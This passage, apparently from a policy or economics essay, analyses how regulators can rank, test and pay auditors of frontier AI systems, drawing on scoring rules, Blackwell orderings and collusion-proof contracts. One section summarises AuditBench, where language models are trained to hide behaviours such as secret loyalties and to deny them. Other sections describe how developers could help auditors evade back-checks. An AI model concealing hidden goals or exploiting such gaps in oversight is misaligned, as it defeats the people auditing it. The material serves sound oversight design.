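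The thresholds of 17% and 18% are based on A suppressing true and false alarms alike. They would barely change if the developer knew which alarms were true and got A to suppress only those.

If both auditors suppress the same share of their flags, A's reports still rank above B's, unless that share is 100%. Ranking by findings therefore gives the right answer when candidates are equally open to influence, although both could be too compromised to be worth using. It gives the wrong answer when the more skilled auditor is also sufficiently more compromised. This could happen in AI auditing, where the people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them.

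Part of the damage occurs because the regulator doesn't know which reports to distrust. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares people who know which source each signal came from with people who see only the signal. The second group learns only from the average source. Suppression fits this model if A is honest in most audits and clears the system automatically in a share s of them. At s = 0.2, a regulator that couldn't tell honest audits from automatic clears would get 0.29 per system. A regulator that could tell them apart would ignore the automatic clears and get 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.53.

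Immorlica and colleagues also prove that people who don't know the source can make up for it with more signals, as long as the average source is not too uninformative. In their model, each signal comes from an independently drawn source. Additional audits would help less than this result suggests, because a developer that has won over an auditor for one audit has probably won it over for the next.

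Blackwell's theorem still holds, and it applies to reports as well as findings. A regulator that wants to use it should compare the matrices of reports after influence. Those matrices depend on s, which depends on what the auditor stands to gain or lose by suppressing a flag, and a ranking of findings leaves that out. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) describes the source in Blackwell's framework as fixed and studies sources that can generate many different experiments from what they know. It finds that ranking such sources in games requires conditions quite different from garbling. An auditor that decides what to report is arguably closer to this kind of source than to Blackwell's.

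### Whether a more independent auditor conveys more

Choosing the most skilled auditor and then making that auditor as independent as possible should reduce suppression, but independence can also change how much an honest auditor conveys, sometimes for the worse. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025) models a financial auditor who knows the right value for an item in a company's accounts and a manager who doesn't. The manager wants to report the highest figure the auditor will accept, and the auditor rejects any figure that is too far from the right one. The auditor loses something by rejecting a figure, and Matsuno defines a more independent auditor as one who loses less, so a more independent auditor accepts only smaller errors.

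Before the manager proposes a figure, the auditor can give truthful guidance. If it reveals the exact value, the manager adds the full margin and the auditor accepts the figure. If it says nothing, the manager may propose a figure the auditor will reject. In Matsuno's first example, the right value is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 9 and the margin is 1. A manager with no guidance proposes 8, which the auditor rejects three quarters of the time. The auditor does best by revealing only which of five equal ranges the value lies in. The manager then always proposes an acceptable figure, and the auditor's expected loss falls by about 70%.

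In the model, a more independent auditor gives narrower ranges, because it accepts less, when all possible values are equally likely and even the lowest is larger than the margin. This may not hold when some possible values are close to zero, because the manager then has little to lose from a rejection and is tempted to gamble on a high figure. To prevent this, a more independent auditor has to narrow its guidance on low values, which lets it be vaguer about high ones, and the total information can decrease.

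The effect can be tiny. In an example with values from 0 to 6, Matsuno's equations imply that the auditor's guidance removes 93.1% of the manager's uncertainty (measured by variance) when the margin is 1, and 93.3% when it is 1.1.

The model's assumptions also limit how far the result applies to AI. The model assumes that the auditor never lies, that the two sides deal with each other only once, and that the manager knows nothing relevant that the auditor doesn't. But an AI developer usually knows much more about its system than an outside auditor. Most importantly, the auditor in the model informs the client, whereas a regulator cares about what the auditor tells the regulator. So the model is a reason not to assume that independence always improves communication, but it is hardly an argument for a less independent auditor.

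### Testing auditors on systems with known faults

Skill is still worth measuring. Suppression can only garble findings, so an auditor's reports are never more useful than they would be if it reported honestly. Suppose auditor D flags 60% of unsafe systems and 20% of safe ones. Of the systems D clears, 11% are unsafe, which is above the 9% line. D is therefore worthless to the regulator in the worked example even if it is perfectly honest, and no payment scheme or independence rule would change that.

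A regulator could screen out candidates like D with a proficiency test, in which each candidate examines systems whose faults the regulator already knows. The test need not be very large. If it used 50 independent faulty systems and required candidates to flag at least 45, an auditor with A's skill would pass about 96% of the time and one with B's skill about 5% of the time.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. The best tool, in which a second model wrote varied passages for the target to complete,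 raised this to 58.0%. One method that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

These scores measure an agent and its tools, not auditing organisations. They suggest that this kind of test can separate strong methods from weak ones, but they also show why one overall score could mislead. With chat alone, the agent found a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to users in 17. When it could also read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 runs and the deference in 41. A regulator should therefore choose test faults that resemble the ones it worries about. The results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour, and the best tool's advantage largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit.

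A regulator would have to change such a test in several ways before using it to license auditors. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, so the results don't measure false alarms. A proficiency test would also need systems with no planted behaviour. The 56 models share 14 behaviours, so they provide less evidence than 56 unrelated faults would. Sheshadri and colleagues released the models publicly, so candidates could study them in advance. An examiner would have to keep its own test systems secret.

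A test can also overstate how well an auditor will do in practice. The auditor might send its best staff, and the examiner will probably give it better access than a developer would. The regulator can reduce both problems by testing the team that will do the audit, under the access terms it will have then. The regulator can't use the same test to estimate s, because a candidate gains nothing by hiding a fault from an examiner who already knows about it.

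## Ranking back-checks by the honesty they can enforce

A regulator may be able to reduce the number of flags an auditor suppresses even if it can't tell what that number is. It can commission a back-check, an independent repeat of part of the audit, and make the auditor's pay depend on how the audit report compares with the back-check's result. The back-check can be much cruder than the audit.

Suppose, in the worked example, that a back-check flags 60% of unsafe systems and 40% of safe ones. It would be worthless as an auditor, because 14% of the systems it clears are unsafe, which is above the 9% line. But the regulator could hire auditor A and pay it a bonus b whenever its report matches the back-check. When A's audit results in a flag, the system is unsafe with probability 0.83, so the back-check also flags it with probability 0.83 × 0.6 + 0.17 × 0.4 ≈ 0.57. A then earns 0.57b on average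 by reporting the flag and 0.43b by suppressing it. When A's audit results in a clear, the back-check agrees with probability 0.60, so A again earns more by reporting honestly.

If the developer offers A less than about 0.13b to suppress a flag, A does best by reporting what it finds. The regulator then gets the full 0.66 per system, minus the bonuses, by using a back-check that would be worth nothing to it on its own. A back-check that never erred would raise the threshold from 0.13b to 0.65b, so with better data the regulator could deter the same offer with a smaller bonus.

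Economists have worked out how to rank data by the incentives they make possible, rather than by what people can learn from them. Here the rankings compare the regulator's back-checks, not the auditors.

### What a regulator can elicit with trusted data

In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers, Healy and Lambert model an analyst who runs a statistical study unobserved and can manipulate the results. After the analyst sends a report, the principal who commissioned the study observes some trusted data from an independent source and pays according to a formula that uses both the report and the data. A piece of information is elicitable if some formula makes a truthful report pay strictly more, on average, than any report that gets that information wrong.

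Their main example is a company that reports to a regulator on the share of patients a drug helps. The company isn't sure of the share, so its knowledge is a probability distribution over the possible values. The regulator tries the drug on one random patient and records x = 1 if it works and x = 0 if it doesn't. One patient says almost nothing about the drug, but the regulator can pay the company 1 − (μ − x)², where μ is the share it reports. If the company's average estimate is m, its expected pay is

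1 − m(1 − m) − (μ − m)²,

which is highest when μ = m. A single trial therefore elicits the mean.

With one trial, the regulator can elicit only the company's mean estimate of the share of patients the drug helps. A company certain that the drug helps exactly half of patients and a company that thinks it helps either everybody or nobody, with equal probability, both give the trial a 1/2 chance of success. They therefore expect the same payment under any formula based on that trial. A second trial distinguishes them, because the first company puts the chance of two successes at 1/4 and the second puts it at 1/2. With two trials, the regulator can elicit the variance as well as the mean, and so learn whether the company is certain of its estimate.

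No finite number of trials is enough to elicit the median or the mode (the most likely value). Suppose the company thinks the drug is equally likely to help nobody, half of patients or everybody. Moving a little probability equally from the two extremes to the middle makes "half" the most likely value, and moving it the other way makes the extremes most likely. The mean stays at one half, so with one trial the company's expected pay for any given report doesn't change. If these three values were the only possible ones, two trials would be enough to elicit the company's whole belief. With n possible values, at most n − 1 observations are needed, provided that each value gives the data a different distribution. But when the share can be anything between 0 and 1, for any finite number of trials there are beliefs with different modes that those trials can't distinguish.

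The safe-or-unsafe case is the easiest, since n is 2. One informative back-check is enough to elicit the exact probability an auditor assigns to a system being unsafe. Failure rates are harder. Suppose an auditor estimates how often attacks get past a model's safeguards, and the regulator tries some random attacks itself. One attack is enough to elicit the auditor's average estimate. But no finite number of attacks can elicit the auditor's exact probability that the rate is above 1%, because that would require an unbiased estimator of whether the rate is above 1%, and a finite sample doesn't provide one. More attacks would let the regulator get closer to eliciting that probability. This limitation matters because safety rules often use thresholds, and back-checks are better at rewarding honest averages than honest probabilities of crossing a threshold.

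The honesty a back-check can enforce also depends on what the parties agree about in advance. Azrieli and colleagues consider an analyst who studies how an outcome depends on characteristics such as age and weight. One observation is enough to elicit everything the analyst believes if everyone accepts that the relationship is linear with normally distributed errors, but only the analyst's average estimates if they accept just that it is linear.

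### Why some noise leaves incentives intact

Suppose the laboratory that runs the regulator's trial reports the true result 90% of the time and the result of a coin toss the other 10%. The noisy result is a garbling of the true one, so by Blackwell's theorem it is never more useful for learning about the drug and is sometimes less useful, but it can enforce exactly as much honesty.

If the drug helps a share θ of patients, a noisy success occurs with probability 0.05 + 0.9θ. With clean data, a payment of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure would give the company θ on average. With noisy data, the regulator can pay 1.056 for a success and −0.056 for a failure, and the company again gets θ on average, whatever θ is. This works for a company that cares only about its average pay, because the noise changes the average in a known way that the payments can reverse, even though nobody can recover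 the true result of a particular trial from the noisy one.

This works as long as the noise matrix has an inverse. It fails if the laboratory returns the opposite of the true result half the time, since the laboratory then has a 50% chance of reporting a success whatever the drug does. A laboratory that *always* returned the opposite would do no harm if the regulator knew about it.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) uses the same idea to score forecasts against a noisy and biased substitute for the truth. On average, forecasters get the same score as if the organisers knew the truth, but only if the organisers know the error rates of this substitute. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies these rules to people's confidence in scientific claims, and describes finding such a substitute as the remaining challenge.

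### Three orders for three limits on payment

Reversing the noise required a negative payment, which a regulator may not be able to impose. Xia ranks checks under different limits on payment.

Let E be the matrix for a back-check, laid out like the auditors' matrices. For a given report, let v be the list of payments, one for each signal. Then Ev is the auditor's expected pay in each state. If two checks can generate the same Ev, they can give a risk-neutral auditor the same incentives, so a check is better if it can generate more of them. Each of Xia's orders ranks E above E′ when the set for E contains the set for E′:

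| Order | Payments allowed | Equivalent condition |
|---|---|---|
| Column space | Any, including unlimited fines | E′ = EG for some matrix G |
| Conic span | Nothing below zero | E′ = EG for some G with no negative entries |
| Zonotope | Between zero and a cap | The sum of any group of columns of E′ equals Ev for some v with entries between 0 and 1 |
| Blackwell | (Ranks data for all decisions) | E′ = EG for some G with no negative entries and rows that sum to 1 |

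In Xia's model, a worker's hidden effort affects an outcome that the employer sees only through a noisy measure. The column space order shows which measure can induce more actions, regardless of cost. The conic span order shows which is cheaper when the worker is risk-neutral and has limited liability, so that the employer can't impose fines. The zonotope order shows which is cheaper when payments also have a cap, and it gives the right cost ranking for every attitude to risk. *Elicitability* arrives at the same three conditions for an analyst who makes a report, and its elicitation order is the column space order.

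A Blackwell ranking implies a zonotope ranking, which implies a conic span ranking, which implies a column space ranking, but the reverse implications can fail. With only two states, the zonotope order matches Blackwell's. The conic span order also matches it if no column of the higher-ranked matrix is a combination of the others. So for a safe-or-unsafe question and an informative check with two signals, only the column space order ranks more pairs than Blackwell's.

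Xia illustrates the orders with a project that can turn out "left" or "right". The worker chooses the probability a of "right" at a personal cost of a². The employer wants a = 1 but sees only one of three measures. The last two columns give the employer's expected payment when the worker is risk-neutral and when the worker values an amount of money at its square root.

| Measure | Signal probabilities if "left" | Signal probabilities if "right" | Cost, risk-neutral | Cost, risk-averse |
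|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 70%, 30% | 30%, 70% | 3.50 | 17.5 |
| E₂ | 40%, 50%, 10% | 10%, 50%, 40% | 2.67 | 17.8 |
| E₃ | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 2.67 | 15.5 |

All three have the same column space, as any informative measures do when there are two states. E₂ ranks above E₁ in the conic span order. Its last signal is four times as likely under "right" as under "left", versus 2.3 times for E₁, so less of a bonus tied to that signal goes to a worker who didn't earn it. But the signal is also rarer, so the bonus has to be bigger, and a risk-averse worker values a big, rare bonus less. E₁ is therefore slightly cheaper to use with such a worker. E₃ ranks above both in every order, because merging some of its signals produces either of the others.

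With three or more states, a back-check can fall short even under the column space order. Liu's monitors P and Q, from the example with two kinds of deviation, show how. P sends its first signal with probability 1/2 when the agent is honest, and its probabilities for the two deviations also average 1/2. If the regulator used one run of P as its back-check, no payment formula could separate an auditor who was sure the agent was honest from one who was sure it had deviated but thought both deviations equally likely. Q has the same problem with a 70:30 mixture of the two deviations, so neither monitor ranks above the other. Two independent runs of either monitor solve the problem, because three states need at most two observations. Repeating a back-check can therefore be worthwhile for incentives, even though no number of runs makes P rank above Q in Blackwell's order.

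The gap between the zonotope order and Blackwell's is narrower. Xia reproduces an example with three states in which the first check identifies the state half the time and otherwise reveals nothing, while the second always rules out one of the two states that didn't occur. Someone asked to name a state that didn't occur would always succeed with the second check but sometimes fail with the first, so the first doesn't rank above the second in Blackwell's order. The first does rank above the second in the zonotope order, because for any payments between 0 and 1 based on the second check, some payments between 0 and 1 based on the first give the same expected pay in every state. The orders differ because information can be used in more ways to make decisions than to set payments, since a payment is only a single number.

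### Paying an auditor to look for faults

These results on reporting assume the analyst already has the information. An auditor also has to find the faults, and a payment scheme that makes it report honestly achieves little if the audit was careless. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, studies a principal who hires an expert to acquire costly information about something that won't be known for years, such as a product's long-term profitability. The principal can't observe what the expert learns, and pays according to the report and some noisy early data.

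If the rows of the principal's matrix are linearly independent, the principal can induce the expert to acquire any feasible information, even when the data are barely informative. With two states, any informative check is enough. Once the payments give the expert the right incentive to learn, inducing honest reporting costs nothing extra. But the amount the principal has to pay grows without limit as the data get noisier.

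The formulas for two states and two signals show how quickly the cost can grow. Suppose the regulator wants the auditor to gain $1 on average by correctly reporting an unsafe system instead of clearing it, and can't impose fines. The cheapest contract pays only when the report and the back-check agree. An auditor that cleared every system without looking would still collect something:

| Back-check is right | Average pay for clearing an unsafe system | Average pay for clearing a safe system |
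|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | $0.23 | $0.53 |
| 60% of the time | $0.80 | $1.20 |
| 51% of the time | $12.00 | $12.50 |

Economists call this kind of payment a rent. Because of these rents, a regulator should care about the quality of its back-checks, even though a very poor one can, in theory, enforce honesty.

Checks rank differently by cost when the task is learning. Xia compares a check with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) with one that has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). Neither ranks above the other in the Blackwell or conic span orders, yet the first is always at least as cheap for inducing an expert to learn. Ranking higher in the conic span order is thus sufficient for a lower cost, but not necessary. The ranking by cost changes because a worker can affect the outcome, whereas an expert can only learn about it. A bonus that depends on the outcome but not on the report therefore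 gives an expert no reason to investigate, so only the differences in pay between reports matter.

### When the developer pays too

In Xia's model of expert incentives, the expert doesn't care which state is true. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that standard scoring rules likewise assume a forecaster cares only about the score. An auditor whom the developer can influence also cares about what the developer will pay.

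Suppose the auditor reports a probability r that the system is unsafe, and its true estimate is m. A trusted check later gives x = 1 if the system is unsafe and x = 0 if it is safe. The regulator pays K[1 − (r − x)²], and the developer pays L for each unit by which the report falls below m. The auditor's expected income is

K − K·m(1 − m) − K(r − m)² + L(m − r).

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives −2K(r − m) − L = 0, so

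r = m − L/(2K).

The auditor understates the risk by L/(2K), or reports zero if m is smaller than that. If K is $1 million and L is $100,000, the distortion is 5 percentage points. An auditor that estimates the risk at 12% reports 7%, and the regulator in the worked example approves a system it should have rejected. Raising K to $10 million cuts the distortion to half a point. No finite K eliminates the distortion, because the regulator's penalty grows with the square of the lie while the developer's payment grows in proportion to it, so the payment exceeds the penalty whenever the lie is small enough.

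Collecting more data doesn't increase the expected penalty for lying. Azrieli and colleagues prove that if two payment schemes give a truthful analyst the same expected pay for every belief, they also impose the same expected penalty for any given lie, whether the regulator runs one trial or ten. To increase that penalty, the regulator has to raise the stakes.

If the regulator knew L, it could add L/(2K) back to the report, or add a term to the score that cancels the developer's offer. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* designs scoring rules for experts who gain from the decision itself. But L can be hard to know, because a developer's influence often takes the form of future contracts or continued access, which are difficult to value and easily hidden.

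A developer would also be more likely to reward approval than to pay for each percentage point by which the auditor lowers its report. Suppose it offers a fixed sum B for a report low enough to win approval, about 9% or less. An auditor with a higher estimate m then reports 9% whenever B is greater than K(m − 0.09)², which means whenever m is within √(B/K) of 9%. If B is $100,000 and K is $1 million, √(B/K) is 0.32, so an auditor that puts the risk at 40% would report 9%. To limit the distortion to 5 points, the regulator would need a K of $40 million. The L/(2K) formula understates the distortion if the developer cares mainly about getting approved.

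Noise makes high stakes harder to use. Suppose the regulator has only the 60/40 back-check and wants to reproduce the score with K at $1 million. For a report of 7%, the regulator would have to pay the auditor about $2.7 million if the back-check clears the system and fine it about $1.6 million if the back-check flags it. Honest auditors would often pay the fine, because this back-check flags 40% of safe systems. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) notes the same problem with penalties under noisy verification, and uses scoring rules that make honesty pay on average. Adding a flat fee of $2 million would ensure that no auditor owed money, but the auditor would receive that fee whatever it reported.

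### What an AI regulator may lack

Someone has to pay the auditor by results, but at present there may be no payment to adjust. METR takes no fee from developers, and Transluce takes none for its pilot with OpenAI. The regulator could instead use something else that auditors value, such as a published accuracy score or a better chance of winning future work. *Elicitability* allows payments to be points on a fixed scale or chances of winning a prize. Both are bounded, however, so the regulator can't raise K at will to match a large developer.

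The regulator also has to know the back-check's error rates. Suppose it believes its back-check flags 60% of unsafe systems and 40% of safe ones, but the developer has learned to hide faults from it and the true figures are 45% and 30%. When auditor A finds a flag, the back-check agrees with probability only 0.42, so under the simple bonus for agreement A would earn more by suppressing the flag, even if the developer offered nothing. A regulator that knew the true figures could restore honesty by paying twice as much for matching flags as for matching clears, because the back-check is still informative.

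The models also assume that the auditor can't learn about the back-check except by learning about the system. Xia considers this likely if the two sides don't know each other's sources. In AI auditing, the developer may arrange access for both the auditor and the back-checker, and know which tests the back-check will repeat. If it told the auditor, the auditor could report honestly on those tests and suppress flags on the others. A regulator can make this harder by choosing the tests at random after it receives the report.

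All of this work assumes trustworthy data, which is a strong assumption for AI systems. Xia's model of expert incentives also assumes that the principal reports the back-check's result honestly, though Xia notes that the principal may have an incentive to misreport it. A regulator could have such an incentive if it owed a large bonus for a matching flag or was under political pressure to approve a system.

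## Paying auditors so that cheating does not pay

Scoring rules can keep an auditor nearly honest against small offers, but a developer waiting for approval of a valuable system could make a very large offer. Economists who study corruption therefore include side deals in their models. They calculate what the developer and the auditor could gain together from a false report, and look for collusion-proof contracts, under which no side deal leaves both of them better off than an honest report. In this approach, the regulator chooses the auditor and the contract together, because a contract that keeps one auditor honest may fail with another.

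### Tirole's three-level model

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) models a principal, a supervisor and an agent, who in AI auditing correspond to the regulator, the auditor and the developer. The agent does the work, the supervisor learns something about it, and the principal sees only the supervisor's report and perhaps some final outcome.

In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer samples the parts and reports to the owner, who sees only that the parts arrive. If the owner could observe every payment between the worker and the engineer, the owner could get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer the same salary whatever the reports contained, since the engineer would have no reason to lie. If those payments are hidden, the worker and the engineer can conceal the faults and split the money they save by avoiding the penalty.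 No contract can then make the engineer's reports informative, so the owner does better not to hire an engineer.

This result holds only if the owner has no other information. Tirole notes that a supervisor can be useful again if the owner also observes an outcome correlated with the quality of the work. For an AI regulator, that outcome could be an accident or the result of a back-check.

### The collusion-proof condition

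Suppose an auditor has found a flag and could suppress it. Let V be what a clear report is worth to the developer, w the reward the regulator pays the auditor for a flag, and q the chance that a back-check exposes the suppression. If the suppression is exposed, the auditor loses L and the developer pays a fine D.

An auditor that suppresses the flag gives up w and expects to lose qL, so it will not accept less than w + qL. The developer will not pay more than V − qD. A deal is possible whenever the second amount is larger than the first, so the contract is collusion-proof if

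w + q(L + D) ≥ V.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, derive this condition for police officers and inspectors who catch offenders. The size of the bribe doesn't appear in it, because bargaining only determines how the two sides split the gain. It also doesn't matter which side pays the fines, as long as both can afford them.

Henke's *Essays on Corruption and Enforcement* (2016) states the same idea more generally. If the auditor and the developer can change one report into another, doing so must not reduce the total they pay the principal. Otherwise they would make the change and share the savings.

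Polinsky and Shavell assume that the two sides strike every deal that would benefit both. This assumption is cautious, because some deals would fail even under a contract that doesn't meet the condition. A developer might worry that the auditor would take the money and then ask for more, or it might offer too little because it doesn't know the auditor's price.

### Auditors A and B when the developer can pay

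In the worked example, approval is worth $50 million to the developer, and back-checks expose suppression with probability 0.15. Auditor A, the more accurate one, is a small specialist that can lose at most $20 million. Auditor B is a large firm that can lose at most $400 million. These limits on liability depend on each auditor's assets and future income. The example assumes for now that the regulator can't fine the developer, so D is zero.

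| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose | $20 million | $400 million |
| Expected penalty for suppressing a flag | $3 million | $60 million |
| Reward per flag needed for honesty | $47 million | None |
| Average reward per audit | $10.8 million | None |
| Value to the regulator if honest | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Value if the regulator offers no reward and trusts every clear | −1.20 | 0.32 |

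The developer can buy A's silence for any amount between $3 million and $50 million. It can't afford B's, which would cost at least $60 million. Without rewards, the regulator should choose B, even though A's findings rank above B's for every possible user by Blackwell's theorem.

A reward of 50 − 3 = $47 million per flag would keep auditor A honest. When honest, A flags 23% of systems, so the rewards would cost an average of 0.23 × 47 ≈ $10.8 million per audit. A's reports are worth 0.34 more than B's, in units where approving a safe system is worth 1. If both auditors charge the same basic fee, paying the rewards makes sense only if approving a safe system is worth more than about 10.8 / 0.34 ≈ $32 million.

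More back-checks can't replace the reward, because even if they exposed every suppressed flag, A would lose only $20 million and the developer could offer up to $50 million. At the current detection rate, A would stay honest without a reward or a fine on the developer only if it had at least $333 million to lose. B is honest by a fairly small margin, since the developer could afford to bribe it if the chance of detection fell below 12.5%.

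B's large liability has a cost even if B never takes a bribe. B misses faults in 4% of its audits, and a regulator may not be able to tell an honest miss from a suppressed flag. If back-checks exposed 15% of these misses and the regulator imposed the full penalty each time, B would lose an average of 0.04 × 0.15 × 400 = $2.4 million per audit, and would presumably charge more to cover it. Also, the $400 million belongs to the firm, and a partner or lead tester hoping for a job at the developer may have far less to lose. A regulator that relies on B's size therefore also relies on B to control its staff.

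Fining the developer for taking part in suppression might be a better way to keep A honest. By the same condition, a fine of 47/0.15 ≈ $313 million would be enough without any reward, and some developers could pay that much. But the regulator would have to prove that the developer took part, which is harder than proving that the report was false.

A heavier penalty for the fault itself has the opposite effect. If the regulator fined developers $30 million for submitting an unsafe system, a flag would cost the developer $80 million and A would need a reward of $77 million. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, find the same effect in a model of shareholders, a manager and an auditor, where a larger punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager may offer. They also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot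 to lose, so a regulator can't solve the problem by penalizing developers lightly.

Bribery also gives the developer less reason to fix an unsafe system before the audit. If the developer and A split the gain equally, the bribe is $26.5 million, so being caught with an unsafe system costs the developer about half as much as losing approval would. In Polinsky and Shavell's numerical example, bribery and extortion together reduce the deterrent from $1,100 to $539.

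### Why rewards for flags produce false flags

An auditor that earns $47 million per flag has a strong reason to flag safe systems. Suppose the regulator catches false flags with probability 0.15 as well, takes back the reward, and fines the auditor everything it can lose. Polinsky and Shavell's condition for honesty on safe systems is then

w ≤ qL/(1 − q) = 3/0.85 ≈ $3.5 million.

A reward of $47 million is far above this. A would gain 0.85 × 47 − 3 ≈ $37 million on average by flagging a system it had found to be safe. It could also threaten to do so and demand money from the developer, which would be willing to pay up to $42.5 million to avoid a false flag. (The other $7.5 million is the value of the 15% chance that the regulator would discover the truth and restore the approval.)

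So no reward prevents both kinds of lie by A. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the best reward in this situation is either the highest one that doesn't encourage false reports or the lowest one that stops bribery, depending on which problem does more damage. If each kind of lie is detected 15% of the time, the regulator can prevent both only when the auditor has at least $153 million to lose. The reward would then be $27 million.

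The regulator may catch false flags more often than false clears, though, because the developer has good reason to contest a false flag but no reason to contest a false clear. If the regulator caught just over 70% of false flags, a $47 million reward would no longer make them profitable for A. However, about 17% of A's honest flags are false alarms, and penalising those would make A more reluctant to report real faults.

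Paying only for flags backed by evidence the auditor can't invent would help. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard information and a subjective assessment as an example of soft. In AI auditing, a test that reliably makes a model help with a cyberattack is fairly hard evidence because the regulator can rerun it, whereas a judgement that the company's safety team is too weak is soft. Rewarding only hard evidence would be safer, but it would draw auditors' attention away from everything else.

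An auditor's reward for flagging a fault should not exceed the value of approval to the developer, even if the auditor must provide hard evidence. If approval is worth $50 million and auditor A earns $60 million for each flag, the developer could plant a fault for A to find. A could then cover the developer's $50 million loss and share the remaining $10 million with the developer.

### Using a second auditor to expose the first

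*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) describes a way to avoid paying auditors for every fault they report. The principal hires two auditors, both of whom would take a bribe, and has them report at the same time without communicating. If their reports differ, the principal rewards the auditor who reported the fault and punishes the other.

A developer with $50 million at stake has to bribe both auditors, so it can offer each only $25 million. Suppose the regulator sets both the reward and the penalty slightly above $25 million. Each auditor then does better by reporting honestly, whatever the other does. If the other lies, the reward for telling the truth exceeds the bribe, and if the other tells the truth, the penalty for lying exceeds the bribe. Because the reports then never differ, the regulator pays no rewards, and its only extra cost is the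 second audit.

Two auditors like A would still not be enough, since each can lose only $20 million. Kofman and Lawarrée cover such shortfalls with non-monetary punishments, from loss of face to prison. In AI, the threat of losing a licence to audit could cover the shortfall, if such licences existed and were valuable.

To save money, the principal may want to send the second auditor only some of the time. Kofman and Lawarrée find that, with rewards and punishments of reasonable size, this fails if the principal always or never tells the auditors whether they are first or second. It works if the principal sometimes tells the second auditor and the developer doesn't know when. An auditor who knows a colleague has already taken a bribe can collect the reward for exposing it, and will therefore demand a larger bribe than the developer has left to offer.

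These results assume that auditors observe the truth without error and can prove it. Two honest auditors with A's error rates would disagree in 9.5% of audits if their errors were independent, so punishing every disagreement would punish many honest mistakes. The results also assume that the auditors cannot coordinate. Kofman and Lawarrée think this is reasonable when the principal can draw on a large pool of auditors, but warn that repetition makes collusion more likely. The pool of frontier AI auditors is small, and four of them have agreed to work inside OpenAI at the same time.

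### When tolerating some suppression costs less

Making a contract collusion-proof may cost more than it saves if most auditors would refuse a bribe anyway. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) assumes that some auditors are honest by nature and that the principal can't tell which. To stop the dishonest ones from colluding, the principal has to reward every auditor, including the honest ones. If it doesn't, collusion by the dishonest auditors weakens the deterrent against cheating.

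Suppose, in the worked example, that approving a safe system is worth $100 million and approving an unsafe one costs $1 billion. An honest A is then worth $66 million per audit, or about $55 million after the rewards. If the regulator pays no rewards and A has probability d of being dishonest and suppressing every flag, A is worth $(66 − 186d) million. Paying no rewards is better than paying them when d is below about 5.8%. When d is above about 18%, an unrewarded A is worth less than B. These figures leave out false flags, and including them would make rewards look worse.

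Henke gives another reason to tolerate bribery. In Henke's model, the auditor either finds proof of the agent's type or finds nothing, and can hide proof that favours the agent. If the principal rewards the auditor for reporting that it found nothing, the auditor may threaten to hide favourable proof unless the agent pays. If the auditor is accurate enough, the principal does better by letting the agent bribe it to report an inconclusive result as favourable, while still preventing extortion. The AI equivalent would be an auditor that ran out of time and reported that the system was safe. Tolerating that seems dangerous because one accident can cost far more than many audits, whereas Henke's principal loses only revenue.

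Tolerating some influence over auditors also puts honest developers at a disadvantage. Henke finds that adding a few agents who never lie or bribe can make the principal worse off. These agents won't offer a bribe after an inconclusive result, so the principal has to either give them better terms, which dishonest agents can also claim, or exclude some honest agents. A regulator that quietly accepted such influence might likewise drive out small developers that refused to use it.

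In Mookherjee and Png's *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (1995), an inspector monitors pollution from a factory and has to be motivated to look for it. Bribes provide some motivation, because an inspector who finds a violation can take money to stay silent. A higher penalty for corruption makes finding violations less profitable and may therefore increase pollution. Mookherjee and Png still conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this conclusion assumes no limit on fines. A regulator that can take only $20 million from A may not be able to eliminate bribery at a reasonable price.

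Their model is still a useful warning that an honest auditor may not be diligent. A developer might even pay the auditor in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add such deals to Tirole's model and find conditions under which the principal can safely ignore them. In AI, the developer and auditor might agree on a short list of tests that both expect the system to pass. The auditor would then have no faults to hide, so a penalty for hiding them would not apply. The regulator would have to penalise the auditor for missing faults, even by honest mistake, or specify the tests itself.

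### Regulators that do not carry out their checks

The expected penalties above assume that the regulator will run its back-checks. But if the penalties deter A from ever suppressing a flag, a back-check costs money and finds nothing. A regulator that decides whether to back-check after reading the report would rather skip it, and an auditor that expects this can suppress flags safely.

Without a binding commitment to re-audit, a regulator will do so only if suppression is common enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose a full re-audit costs $5 million and is certain to expose a suppressed flag. With the values above, approving a system that A had flagged would cost society about $809 million on average, so a regulator that counted the whole loss would re-audit if more than 0.6% of clears hid a flag. An agency on a tight budget might act as though exposing a suppressed flag were worth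 only $25 million. It would then re-audit only if at least 20% of clears hid a flag, which is close to the 23% that would hide one if A suppressed every flag.

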